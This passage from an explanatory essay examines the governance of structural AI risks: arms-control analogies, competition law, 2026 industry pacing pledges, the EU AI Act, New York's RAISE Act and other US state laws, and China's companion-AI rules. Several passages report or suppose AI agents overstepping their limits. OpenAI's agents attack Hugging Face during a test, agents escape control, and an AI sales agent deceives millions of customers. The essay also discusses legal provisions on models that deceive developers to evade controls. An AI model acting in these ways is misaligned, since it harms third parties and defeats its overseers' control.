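- technical means to monitor those lines
- political means to punish breaches credibly

They warned that meeting all four would not guarantee success. Monitoring and punishment also depend on each other. In the two-firm example, the regulator caught every breach, so a penalty of 1.5 outweighed the gain of 1 from going fast. If it caught only half, the expected penalty would be 0.75 and both firms would race again.

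Zwetsloot and Dafoe mentioned the Montreal Protocol and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty as cases where states held off the dangers of a new technology, at least for a while. They did not check whether either treaty met the conditions, but the history of both is well known.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, chiefly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then common in refrigerators and spray cans. It meets all four conditions fairly well. Chemists had warned since 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone, and in 1985 scientists reported a large seasonal loss over Antarctica, so governments broadly agreed on the problem. They first agreed to halve CFC use in industrial countries and later to end it. Each country reports its production and trade, and scientists can check the reports by measuring the gases in the air. In 2018 researchers found that emissions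 of one banned CFC had been rising. Later work traced much of the rise to eastern China, and emissions then fell again. Members punish countries that stay outside the agreement by restricting trade in the chemicals with them. They also run a fund that helps poorer countries pay for substitutes, which gives those countries another reason to join.

CFCs were unusually easy to regulate because a few companies made most of them and could sell substitutes instead. A company that gives up a more capable AI model may have nothing comparable to sell.

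The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 is closer to the nuclear example of structural risk. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against long-range missiles. A defence may sound harmless, but a state that can shoot down whatever survives its first strike has less reason to hold back. In the earlier model, a government struck first once it put the chance of being attacked above *F*/*S*, its loss from striking first divided by its loss from being struck, which was 80/100. A missile shield might stop little of a full attack but most of a weakened retaliation. If it cut *S* to 95 and *F* to 30, the threshold would fall to:

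30/95 = 32 per cent

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty set clear limits on the United States and the Soviet Union. It allowed each country two defended sites, later reduced to one, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. Satellites could detect large radars and launchers, and both governments promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. American officials complained for years that a radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia broke the treaty, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted that it did.

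The treaty lasted 30 years even though no authority could punish a breach and either government could leave on six months' notice. Each relied on the other's fear of a new arms race. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, arguing that the United States needed defences against terrorists and hostile states with a few missiles, and the treaty ended in June 2002. The two governments no longer agreed on what the problem was, and Russia could not deter the United States from leaving.

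### Tools for particular risks

Within one country, a legislature can bind every competitor, so it can use familiar tools, such as competition law for the risk of monopoly. A regulator can stop a dominant AI company from buying its rivals, or make it share data that newcomers need. Punishing misconduct would be less useful, because a company can become a monopoly without doing anything wrong.

Tax can affect how quickly employers replace workers. Suppose a clerk earns £30,000 and her employer also pays a 15 per cent payroll tax, for a total of £34,500. If software could do the same work for £32,000, the employer would save money by replacing her. If the government raised the same revenue from a tax on profits instead, keeping her would be cheaper. This reform would not save her job if the software cost only £5,000.

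Labour policy would then have to deal with the consequences, for example through retraining or payments that replace part of lost wages. These payments would not restore the bargaining power that Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose.

Safety duties that apply to every developer are suited to a race between developers, as in the two-firm example. Similarly, a general limit on selling personal data would protect the shop that already respects its customers' privacy. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought the biggest practical obstacle to such domestic measures was usually regulators' lack of money and expertise.

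States have no common legislature to govern the risks between them, so they have to rely on other tools, such as treaties. A treaty can limit weapons that make a first strike attractive, as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did. Limiting AI that finds submarines would be harder, because the advance may be in software, which satellites cannot see. Verification is difficult for the same reason in a race to build advanced AI. A photograph can show that a country has built a large data centre, but not whether its computers are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

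Crisis channels require less of governments. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In the model, talking over such a line does not change *F* or *S*, but it may lower a government's estimate of the chance that its rival is about to attack. Crisis channels are especially well suited to the cybersecurity dilemma, because a government that finds intruders in its networks may urgently need to know whether they are spies, saboteurs or AI agents that have escaped someone's control.

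### What companies and governments promised in 2026

In 2026 AI companies and governments tried several of these tools. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but in February it loosened that policy. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies instead on published safety plans and risk reports. This is one of the clearest examples of structural pressure on a developer, because the policy makes caution depend on what rivals are doing.

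In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It describes each company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace, which it says do not yet exist, but it commits nobody to slowing down. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reported disagreement among the signatories. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take, while Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but preferred having a plan to panicking. OpenAI told CNN that it hoped to contribute to government-led work (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a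 slowdown*).

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had signed the letter and went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger. Anthropic committed itself only to giving evaluators this access, and OpenAI soon made the same commitment.

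Evaluators could do some of the monitoring that a collective rule needs, but their access and independence are in doubt. thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* praised both companies for letting evaluators in but said the companies had not given them the full access promised, partly to protect trade secrets. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reported that Anthropic was paying one evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years. That income may make Accenture hesitate to report Anthropic.

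On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a White House accord on what his administration calls "super intelligence". The companies promised internal controls, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent board committee. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the accord's premise that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". That premise treats the danger as separate accidents and misuses, each for one company to prevent. The accord does not limit the speed of development or penalise companies that break it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out that it also sets no common testing method and appoints no common auditor. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to develop standards.

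The United States and China agreed that month to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI. Washington called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while Beijing called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei welcomed the channel. The channel might prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but neither government accepted a limit on what it could build. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's development.

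Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, outlined a US law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* lists the law's main elements as mandatory risk assessments, independent tests with government power to block unsafe models, embedded evaluators, a waiting period (possibly 60 to 90 days) before a powerful new model could help develop its successor, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before going further.

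Suppose that each model helps to build the next and that building one takes 90 days. A company could produce about four generations a year, or 2.4 if the rule added a 60-day wait to each. If automation cut the building time to 10 days, the company could produce 36 generations a year without the wait but only about five with it. The rule would therefore matter most if progress sped up. Older models could presumably keep doing research during the wait, which would weaken the rule's effect.

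Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself, with an exception for safety research. In the fast case, that would still allow 15 generations a year. The company also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. According to Freedom Bunker's unsigned article *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei called this delay very substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The article also reported that Google had released four frontier models since mid-October. The Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* noted that Anthropic had also released two new frontier models earlier in November.

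The table compares these steps with Zwetsloot and Dafoe's conditions.

| Step in 2026 | Shared definition of the problem | Agreed lines | Monitoring | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revised policy (February) | No, it is one company's policy | None for rivals | Partly, through its own reports | None |
| *Pacing the Frontier* (July) | Partly, among employees | None | None yet | None |
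| Amodei's first essay (September) | Partly, as some rival executives agreed | None yet | Partly, through evaluators at two companies | None |
| White House accord (September) | Partly, but it leaves out competition | No common limit | Partly, through auditors the companies hire | None |
| US-China dialogue (September) | Not yet | None | None, beyond reports of incidents | None |
| Amodei's outline of a law (November) | Only if Congress accepts it | Yes, if enacted | Yes, if enacted | Yes, if enacted, within the United States |

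None of the five steps before November includes a punishment, but that matters less if competition can reward caution, as Amodei believes it can. He tells new recruits to explain to the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in the practice. OpenAI's promise to admit evaluators fits this account, and the stock market's reaction to the November essay may fit it too. Parekh noted in *AI* (2026) that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading, though one morning's prices are weak evidence of what investors will tolerate. The February policy is evidence against Amodei's view, and it came from the company that had most publicly staked its reputation on caution.

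Some critics think even Amodei's law would do too little. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because an authoritarian state might then build such systems first.

### How competition law limits a joint slowdown

If no law forces companies to slow down, they might agree among themselves to do it, but in the United States such an agreement could be illegal. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could see a joint slowdown as competitors agreeing to restrict output or innovation. A statute on joint research gives only partial protection. A company can legally delay its own model, so Anthropic's six-week delay is lawful, but a promise to wait if OpenAI also waits might not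 be.

By 21 September, nine days after Amodei's first essay, customers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down and that this could harm paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Publicly supporting a slowdown does not by itself prove that the companies agreed to one.

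Lawyers disagree about whether safety would be a defence. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* quotes John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, who thinks the companies have hurt their case by talking about slowing down. In his view, competition economists consider whether an agreement reduces output before they consider its motive, so companies that jointly wrote safety procedures, and released models later as a result, would be in a better position. David Lawrence, a former Justice Department official, argues that an agreement that prevents a catastrophe increases output in the end. A 1978 Supreme Court decision makes his argument harder to win. A society of engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price, saying that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that it was for Congress to consider whether competition itself is harmful.

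A broad exemption from competition law could be dangerous. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion because they had worked together on cleaner exhaust technology and then agreed not to do better than the law required. If AI companies were allowed to negotiate a common pace, they could likewise agree on a low level of safety that suited them.

*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported in October that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it would protect the leading companies from new rivals. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that officials have pointed to a 2014 statement that lets companies share technical information about cyber threats.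 The statement would probably cover a warning that agents had escaped from a test, but it does not clearly cover an agreement on when to release a model.

A statute avoids most of this difficulty, because companies that obey the same law have not made an agreement with one another. It also binds companies that would never have joined a voluntary agreement. But the leading companies may still shape the law to suit themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but asks why the industry should be allowed to regulate itself when Amodei's company is winning that race. This is a good reason to let an independent agency choose the limits and the evaluators, but it is not a reason to have no limits.

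### The case for ordinary regulation

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, doubt that competition over AI needs such unusual measures. They point out that companies in many industries, including mining, steamboats, meatpacking and early aviation, have competed by cutting safety. Companies did so because the harm fell on workers, passengers or customers. This competition ended once regulators held the companies responsible for the harm through inspections, standards or liability.

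Narayanan and Kapoor see the same pattern in self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and became the leader. Its more aggressive competitor Cruise lost its California permit to carry passengers without a driver and later closed, and Uber sold its self-driving unit. They conclude that AI races are specific to individual sectors, whose regulators should deal with them. They worry more about how people use AI than about competition to develop it. They also see no straightforward reason for countries to compete by neglecting safety, because a country that lets its hospitals use unsafe software mostly harms its own patients.

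Their argument fits the Uber crash well, since Arizona could have supervised the tests and Uber's reforms did not ruin its competitors. It fits the intrusion into Hugging Face badly because OpenAI's agents attacked another company during a test, before anyone had sold the model to a hospital, bank or car maker, so no sector's regulator was responsible. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet. Such harm would spread beyond the country that had allowed the test.

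Narayanan and Kapoor accept that social media went less well than self-driving cars, partly because the effects of a recommendation system on people are much harder to prove. The translators have the same problem. A review on Jotwell, a site about legal scholarship, says that the case for treating AI as normal is not a case against laws on present harms such as job displacement. Ordinary regulation may therefore be the right answer to some structural risks, but lawmakers would still have to pass it.

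Structural risks are harder to govern when they arise between states. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, though the lack of a common regulator matters most there. No body has the power over air forces that an aviation authority has over airlines, so nobody can ground an air force that trusts its targeting software too much because it fears a faster enemy. The essay *ai is not normal technology* accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be right but insists that the West must not slow its defensive capabilities while its adversaries speed up their offensive ones. An official in Beijing could make the same argument about the West, and if both sides act on it, they will enter an arms race in which each believes it is defending itself.

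Another objection is that structural risks vary too much for any general policy, which is one reason Shah and colleagues left them out of their plan. The responses to different structural risks can even conflict. Splitting up a dominant developer reduces the danger of monopoly but adds competitors to the race. A few large companies would find it easier to agree on safety, but also easier to form a cartel. Amodei wants the United States to seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports, which Kilian thinks have increased distrust between the two countries.

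This objection rules out a single law or agency for structural risk. It has less force against Zwetsloot and Dafoe's conditions, which apply to both a payroll tax and an arms treaty without prescribing either. A tax authority can already define, monitor and punish evasion, so the obstacle to a new tax on automation is mainly political. To limit military AI, governments would first have to find something they could both define and observe.

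## What AI laws cover and leave out

Several legislatures have passed AI laws that, unlike the voluntary White House accord, let officials punish companies that break them. None of these laws sorts risks into accidents, misuse and structural risks, so how well each law covers each class depends on the harms and systems it defines.

### Bans and high-risk systems in the EU

The EU AI Act became law in 2024 and mostly regulates AI by how it is used. Its first article lists requirements for "high-risk" systems and bans on certain practices, among other rules, according to the copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws.

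The Act's first bans took effect in February 2025. For example, employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act also bans scoring people on their social behaviour and then treating them badly in unrelated matters. Because the ban covers the practice itself, a court need not decide whether the user meant well. A city that refused people library cards based on such scores could not defend itself by showing that it wanted to encourage good conduct.

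The bans can also reduce structural pressure, as can other rules that bind every competitor. A shop chain that dislikes emotion-reading software does not have to buy it to keep up with its rivals.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment adds bans, effective 2 December 2026, on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. The bans target products like the "nudify" apps that Hoffmann classed as harm by design.

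The same amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems. These include AI for uses listed in the law, such as helping decide who gets a job, a loan or a public benefit, and AI safety components in products such as lifts. Providers will have to manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible, starting on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Commission published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk only in May 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. If a European authority used a program like the one that miscalculated disabled people's care in Arkansas, its provider would not have to meet these duties until December 2027.

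Providers of high-risk systems must also consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse". In the European Commission's *Article 3*, the Act defines this unusually mildly, as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour. Suppose a receptionist uses appointment software to judge which patients are sickest, and a patient dies. The receptionist meant no harm, so this is an accident by Byrnes's test but misuse under the Act.

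The high-risk rules apply to each system separately. If every bank in a country buys an accurate credit-scoring system that meets all the requirements, and the systems have learned from similar data, they may all reject the same people. Those people then cannot get a loan by trying another bank, even though no single system is at fault.

### Whether "systemic risk" includes structural harm

Since August 2025, the Act has placed separate duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it classes as models with systemic risk. Providers must test these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act uses "systemic" differently from the *International AI Safety Report*. It defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must also have a significant impact on the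 EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to, for example, public health, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". The harm must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning through the companies that build on a model and their customers.

Much of this is broad enough to include structural harm such as mass unemployment, which would affect society as a whole. *Recital 110*, part of the Act's introductory notes as published by the Future of Life Institute, covers effects on democratic processes and economic security, as well as the risk that one event sets off a chain reaction affecting an entire city.

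The main obstacle is the word "specific". High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. If dozens of ordinary models can translate a contract, the fall in translators' pay is not specific to the most advanced ones. If only one new model could do most of an accountant's work, the risk to accountants might qualify at first. But a literal reading would exclude that risk two years later, when cheap models could do the same work and many more accountants were losing their jobs.

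The experts who led the drafting of the Act's code of practice for these models favour a narrow reading. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an unofficial copy of part of the code, they say they expected the duties to apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and they cite estimates that hundreds of models will soon exceed that threshold. They therefore want the Commission to clarify that the duties cover only risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. This would spare companies behind the frontier a lot of paperwork but would also make the definition less useful against harm from widespread, ordinary AI.

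### What the Code of Practice requires

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for providers to meet their duties under the Act. Providers that sign it must always assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control over a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

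Loss of control is mainly an accident risk, while cyberattacks and manipulation are mainly misuse risks. The weapons category explicitly includes both attacks and accidents. None of the four categories is primarily structural.

Providers must also look for other systemic risks, as CSET notes in its summary of the Code. The Code lists many examples for them to consider, including risks to economic security, democratic processes, public mental health and the environment, as well as concentration of power. But each provider decides for itself which of these risks its model poses. For concentration of power, a provider must judge whether its own success endangers society, and it has an obvious incentive to conclude that it doesn't.

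If a provider identifies such a risk, the Code requires it to estimate the risk and go ahead only if the risk is acceptable. For the four compulsory risks, the provider must define measurable levels of danger based on what a model can do. For other risks, it may use different criteria if such levels are unsuitable. This flexibility is sensible because laboratory tests of a model cannot show how many clerks employers will dismiss.

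The Code's suggested safety measures are much better suited to misuse and accidents than to structural harm. They include filtering requests, training a model to refuse some of them and initially giving access only to vetted users. A model can refuse to help make a nerve agent and still be useful to chemists. But training it to refuse all clerical work would protect few clerks' jobs, because employers would buy a competitor's model instead.

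The Code is most specific about model theft. Providers must plan for attackers roughly as capable as ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. They need not take these precautions for a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, since a thief would have little reason to steal it.

### Three American state laws

The US states of California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on frontier AI. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed with SB 315 on 6 July 2026 and became the first of the three to require independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

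All three cover companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the European threshold. The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", whose annual revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. The three laws also share a definition of catastrophic risk, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives in full. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from "a single incident" in which the model does one of three things:

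- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

A large developer must publish a plan for managing these risks and follow it. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally. This last requirement matters because the attack on Hugging Face came from an internal test.

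The table shows the main differences. The New York column is based on the amending bill published by the New York State Assembly (2026), and the Illinois column on the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with safety plans and audits from 1 January 2028 |
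| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Notable additional duty | None | Disclosure of major owners every two years | Independent audit every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

In all three states, a developer must report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

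The Illinois auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and its fee may not depend on what it finds. But it checks only whether the company has done what the law requires, which includes following its own safety plan, and not whether the plan is strict enough. Under all three laws, a company may weaken its plan in response to a rival's progress as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This makes competitive pressure easier to see but does not set a minimum standard that every company must meet.

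The penalties are also small compared with the possible gains. A company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in about $9.6 million a week. If ignoring its safety plan let it release a product with that much weekly revenue a week earlier, it would gain far more than the maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation. The risk of losing its reputation or being sued under other laws might still deter it, though the New York and Illinois laws do not themselves let victims sue.

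### Accidents and misuse that the definition misses

SB 53 comes closest to naming the classes of risk, since its preamble refers to catastrophic risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions". New York's version repeats most of that sentence but drops the distinction, and the Illinois law has no preamble. None of the three laws mentions structural risks.

The definition also leaves out some malicious uses and malfunctions. Suppose a frontier model running a power grid wrongly predicts demand during a heatwave and causes a power cut that kills 60 people. The model neither helped anyone make a weapon nor evaded anyone's control, and a person who made the same honest mistake would not normally be guilty of murder or assault. Taken literally, the definition therefore excludes the disaster, although it killed more than 50 people.

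Some misuse falls outside it too. If a criminal gang uses a model to plan a cyberattack but supervises every step, the attack is not covered, because the model is under meaningful human oversight. The attack would be covered if the gang left the model to carry it out on its own. This is odd, because the harm and the criminals' intentions could be the same in both cases.

Developers must also report some incidents that fall short of a catastrophe, but few qualify, as the intrusion into Hugging Face shows. As far as is known, it killed or injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion of damage. It could therefore be reportable only under the laws' provision on models that deceive their developer to get round its controls. That provision excludes tests designed to elicit such deception, and requires the behaviour to show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The exclusion probably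 would not apply, because OpenAI's agents were supposed to hack software in their test, not escape from it. It is debatable whether their behaviour met the other conditions.

Other laws fill some of these gaps. Most state AI laws deal with bias, discrimination or the deception of consumers, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*. People harmed by faulty software may also be able to sue under product liability rules.

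### Why a single incident matters

The requirement of a single incident excludes much of the harm that builds up slowly. Suppose that a company's AI sales agent lies to 60 million customers over two years and takes an average of $20 from each. The total is:

60,000,000 × $20 = $1.2 billion

If a person did this, it would be theft by false pretences. Nobody supervised the agent, and the loss exceeds $1 billion, so the risk would probably qualify if the two years counted as one incident. But none of the three laws defines "incident", and a court might find 60 million separate incidents of $20 each.

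An earlier draft of SB 53 covered harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Two years of similar lies could well be a course of conduct, so the draft would probably have covered them. The enacted law keeps only "a single incident".

Even the draft would not have helped if several companies had caused the harm. Suppose four companies each sell an agent that cheats 15 million customers. The public still loses $1.2 billion, but each company's agent takes only $300 million, so each developer could truthfully report that its own model posed no catastrophic risk.

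Falling wages meet even less of the definition. No single incident caused the translators' losses, a lower wage is probably not damage to property, and translation is not one of the three kinds of dangerous behaviour. Deleting the words "single incident" would therefore still leave out unemployment. New York and Illinois also exclude losses in share value, so if AI trading systems caused another flash crash, the fall in share prices would not count towards the threshold.

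There are good reasons for a narrow definition. A developer can estimate whether its model would help someone make a nerve agent, but not how much the model would lower wages. A law requiring developers to prevent every harmful social change they contribute to would be almost impossible to obey.

### China's rules on human-like AI

China's new rules on AI services that imitate human companions took effect on 15 July 2026. The South China Morning Post's *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (2026) reported that the two companies were withdrawing some of their agents beforehand.

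Draft rules that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 would bar providers from designing their services to replace people's social lives or make users addicted. Providers would have to remind users to take a break after more than two hours of continuous use, and have a person take over if a user talked about suicide. A service would need a security assessment once it had a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

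Shah and colleagues gave AI companions that distract people from real relationships as an example of structural risk. A company whose companion encourages users to log off may lose them to a competitor whose companion begs them to stay, so it helps that the rules bind every provider. The draft also based its assessment on the number of users rather than on computing power or a dramatic incident.

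But most of these measures protect users one at a time. A reminder after two hours may help a lonely man go to bed, but it does not help much if most of his friends also prefer their AI companions and nobody is free to see him the next day.

### The laws compared

In the table, "covered" means that a law imposes duties aimed at that class of risk, for the systems it regulates. "Partly covered" means that the law addresses only some forms of the risk. The classifications are interpretations, because no law uses the three classes.

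| Law | Accident | Misuse | Structural risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: bans | Partly covered: the ban on manipulation can apply to unintended effects (Article 5) | Partly covered: listed practices only (Article 5) | Partly covered: every competitor must give up the listed practices (Article 5) |
| EU AI Act: high-risk systems | Covered from December 2027: risk management (Article 9) | Partly covered: foreseeable misuse (Article 9) and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Not covered: duties concern individual systems (Article 9) |
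| EU AI Act: general-purpose models with systemic risk | Covered: risk assessment (Article 55), including loss of control (Code, Appendix 1.4) | Covered: risk assessment (Article 55), including weapons and cyberattacks (Code, Appendix 1.4) | Partly covered: harm to "society as a whole" (Article 3(65)), if specific to the most advanced capabilities |
| California SB 53 | Partly covered: loss of control and some unsupervised acts (section 22757.11) | Partly covered: help with weapons and some unsupervised attacks (section 22757.11) | Not covered: single incident (section 22757.11) |
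| New York RAISE Act | Partly covered: same definition (section 1420) | Partly covered: same definition (section 1420) | Not covered: single incident (section 1420) |
| Illinois SB 315 | Partly covered: same definition (section 5) | Partly covered: same definition (section 5) | Not covered: single incident (section 5) |
| China's rules on human-like AI, as drafted | Partly covered: help for users in distress | Partly covered: limits on manipulating users | Partly covered: limits on dependence |

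Exemptions for military and government activity also keep the nuclear crisis, the standard example of structural risk, outside the European and American laws. The EU AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The three state laws exclude risks from lawful activity of the federal government, which would normally include the Navy's use of AI to track another country's submarines. Even with a much broader definition of harm, these laws would leave that danger to treaties and the armed forces.

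## Whether structural risks are neglected

"Neglected" can mean that a risk gets too little research, that too few laws address it, or that people do too little to reduce it, given its size. Gaps in AI laws do not by themselves show that structural risks are neglected, because tax law, competition law or treaties may deal with some of them.

A risk can be neglected in one of these senses but not in the others. Economists were studying automation long before chatbots existed, yet none of the AI laws in Europe or the three American states protects translators' pay. A risk that only 50 people study may not be neglected if it is very small.

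Kilian's complaint was mainly about research, while Justin was more concerned with effort. Writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where people discuss how to do the most good, Justin argued that structural risks "might end up being the most important" and that people working on AI safety should give them more attention.

### Reasons to expect neglect

One reason for the neglect is that no single company is responsible for structural risks. Justin's example is petroleum, which has led to urban air pollution, microplastics, aggressive oil states and rising seas, although nobody can blame these on a particular person or act. A driver who fills a tank adds almost nothing to any of them. A developer may lose customers if its model leaks their data, but not if wages fall across a whole profession. Google DeepMind gave a similar reason for leaving structural risks out of its safety plan.

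When harm is gradual, courts also have few occasions to act and newspapers have few events to report. Justin argues that people have to understand structural risks well in advance and steer companies and governments away from them early. But evidence is scarcest in the early years, so a funder would have to pay for work on harm that might never happen. He suggests copying climate scientists, who project how the causes of harm will develop and look for places where society is vulnerable. For AI, this would mean tracking how quickly particular capabilities improve and spread.

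Studying structural risks also takes people with different training. A chemist and a programmer can test whether a model helps someone make a nerve agent, but judging whether better surveillance would make a nuclear crisis more dangerous requires knowing how governments behaved in past crises. This is why it matters that social scientists had been slow to take up the subject, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe noted in 2019.

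Justin also suspects that misuse and misalignment get attention because they are the first dangers anyone would think of. He compares them to the Victorian economist William Stanley Jevons's fear that Britain would run out of coal. Jevons missed climate change because he did not consider what would happen if people kept finding fuel and burning it. The comparison is a good reason to look beyond the obvious fear, but not to favour structural risks in particular, because running out of coal was itself a structural risk. It would have resulted from millions of people sensibly buying fuel, and one customer fewer would not have prevented it.

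### What the MIT AI Risk Repository counts

One way to test whether structural risks are neglected is to count the risks that writers on AI discuss. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) collected 1,725 risks from 74 documents that list or classify AI risks. They chose 43 of these documents from 17,288 articles, with the help of software that learned from their earlier choices, and had added the other 31 on experts' recommendations by December 2025. The 74 include Critch and Russell's taxonomy and Hendrycks and colleagues' overview.

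The researchers coded each risk by its cause, keeping to the original authors' wording. They counted a risk as intentional if the harm was an expected result of pursuing a goal and as unintentional if it was unexpected. Each group made up 35 per cent of the risks, and the remaining 30 per cent were coded as "other".

This last group contains risks whose descriptions left the intent unclear or allowed for both kinds, so it is not a count of structural risks. One example is a warning that outside web tools can cause privacy problems, which does not specify whether anyone exploits the tools on purpose. Structural risks can also fall into the other two groups. Critch and Russell's taxonomy includes diffusion of responsibility as one of its six types, but none of its risks is under "other".

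A separate classification by type of harm is more informative. It has seven domains, divided into 24 subdomains. Most structural risks belong in the domain of socioeconomic and environmental harm, which has six subdomains:

- concentration of power and unfair distribution of benefits
- greater inequality and worse jobs
- loss of value of human work and creativity
- competitive dynamics, meaning races that lead developers or states to release unsafe systems
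- governance failure, meaning rules and oversight that do not keep up with AI
- environmental harm

More than 75 per cent of the documents cover this domain, and the same is true of the domain for failures and limitations of AI systems. Slattery and colleagues hope their review will discourage people from writing more lists that repeat socioeconomic harms. This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the neglect claim, that people who write about AI risk hardly mention structural harm.

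A document counts towards the figure if it covers any one of the six subdomains, so the figure does not show how many documents discuss competitive dynamics or governance failure. A document that mentions only the electricity used by data centres counts as much as one with a chapter on arms races. On average, the documents cover only 8 of the 24 subdomains. Intentional risks, most of which the documents attribute to people, appear in well over four-fifths of the documents, but that category is also broad.

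Risks from many AI systems interacting have their own subdomain, under system failures. They include collusion and failures that spread from one system to another, as in the flash crash of 2010. Only 7 per cent of the documents cover them, so this kind of structural risk does look neglected, at least in general lists.

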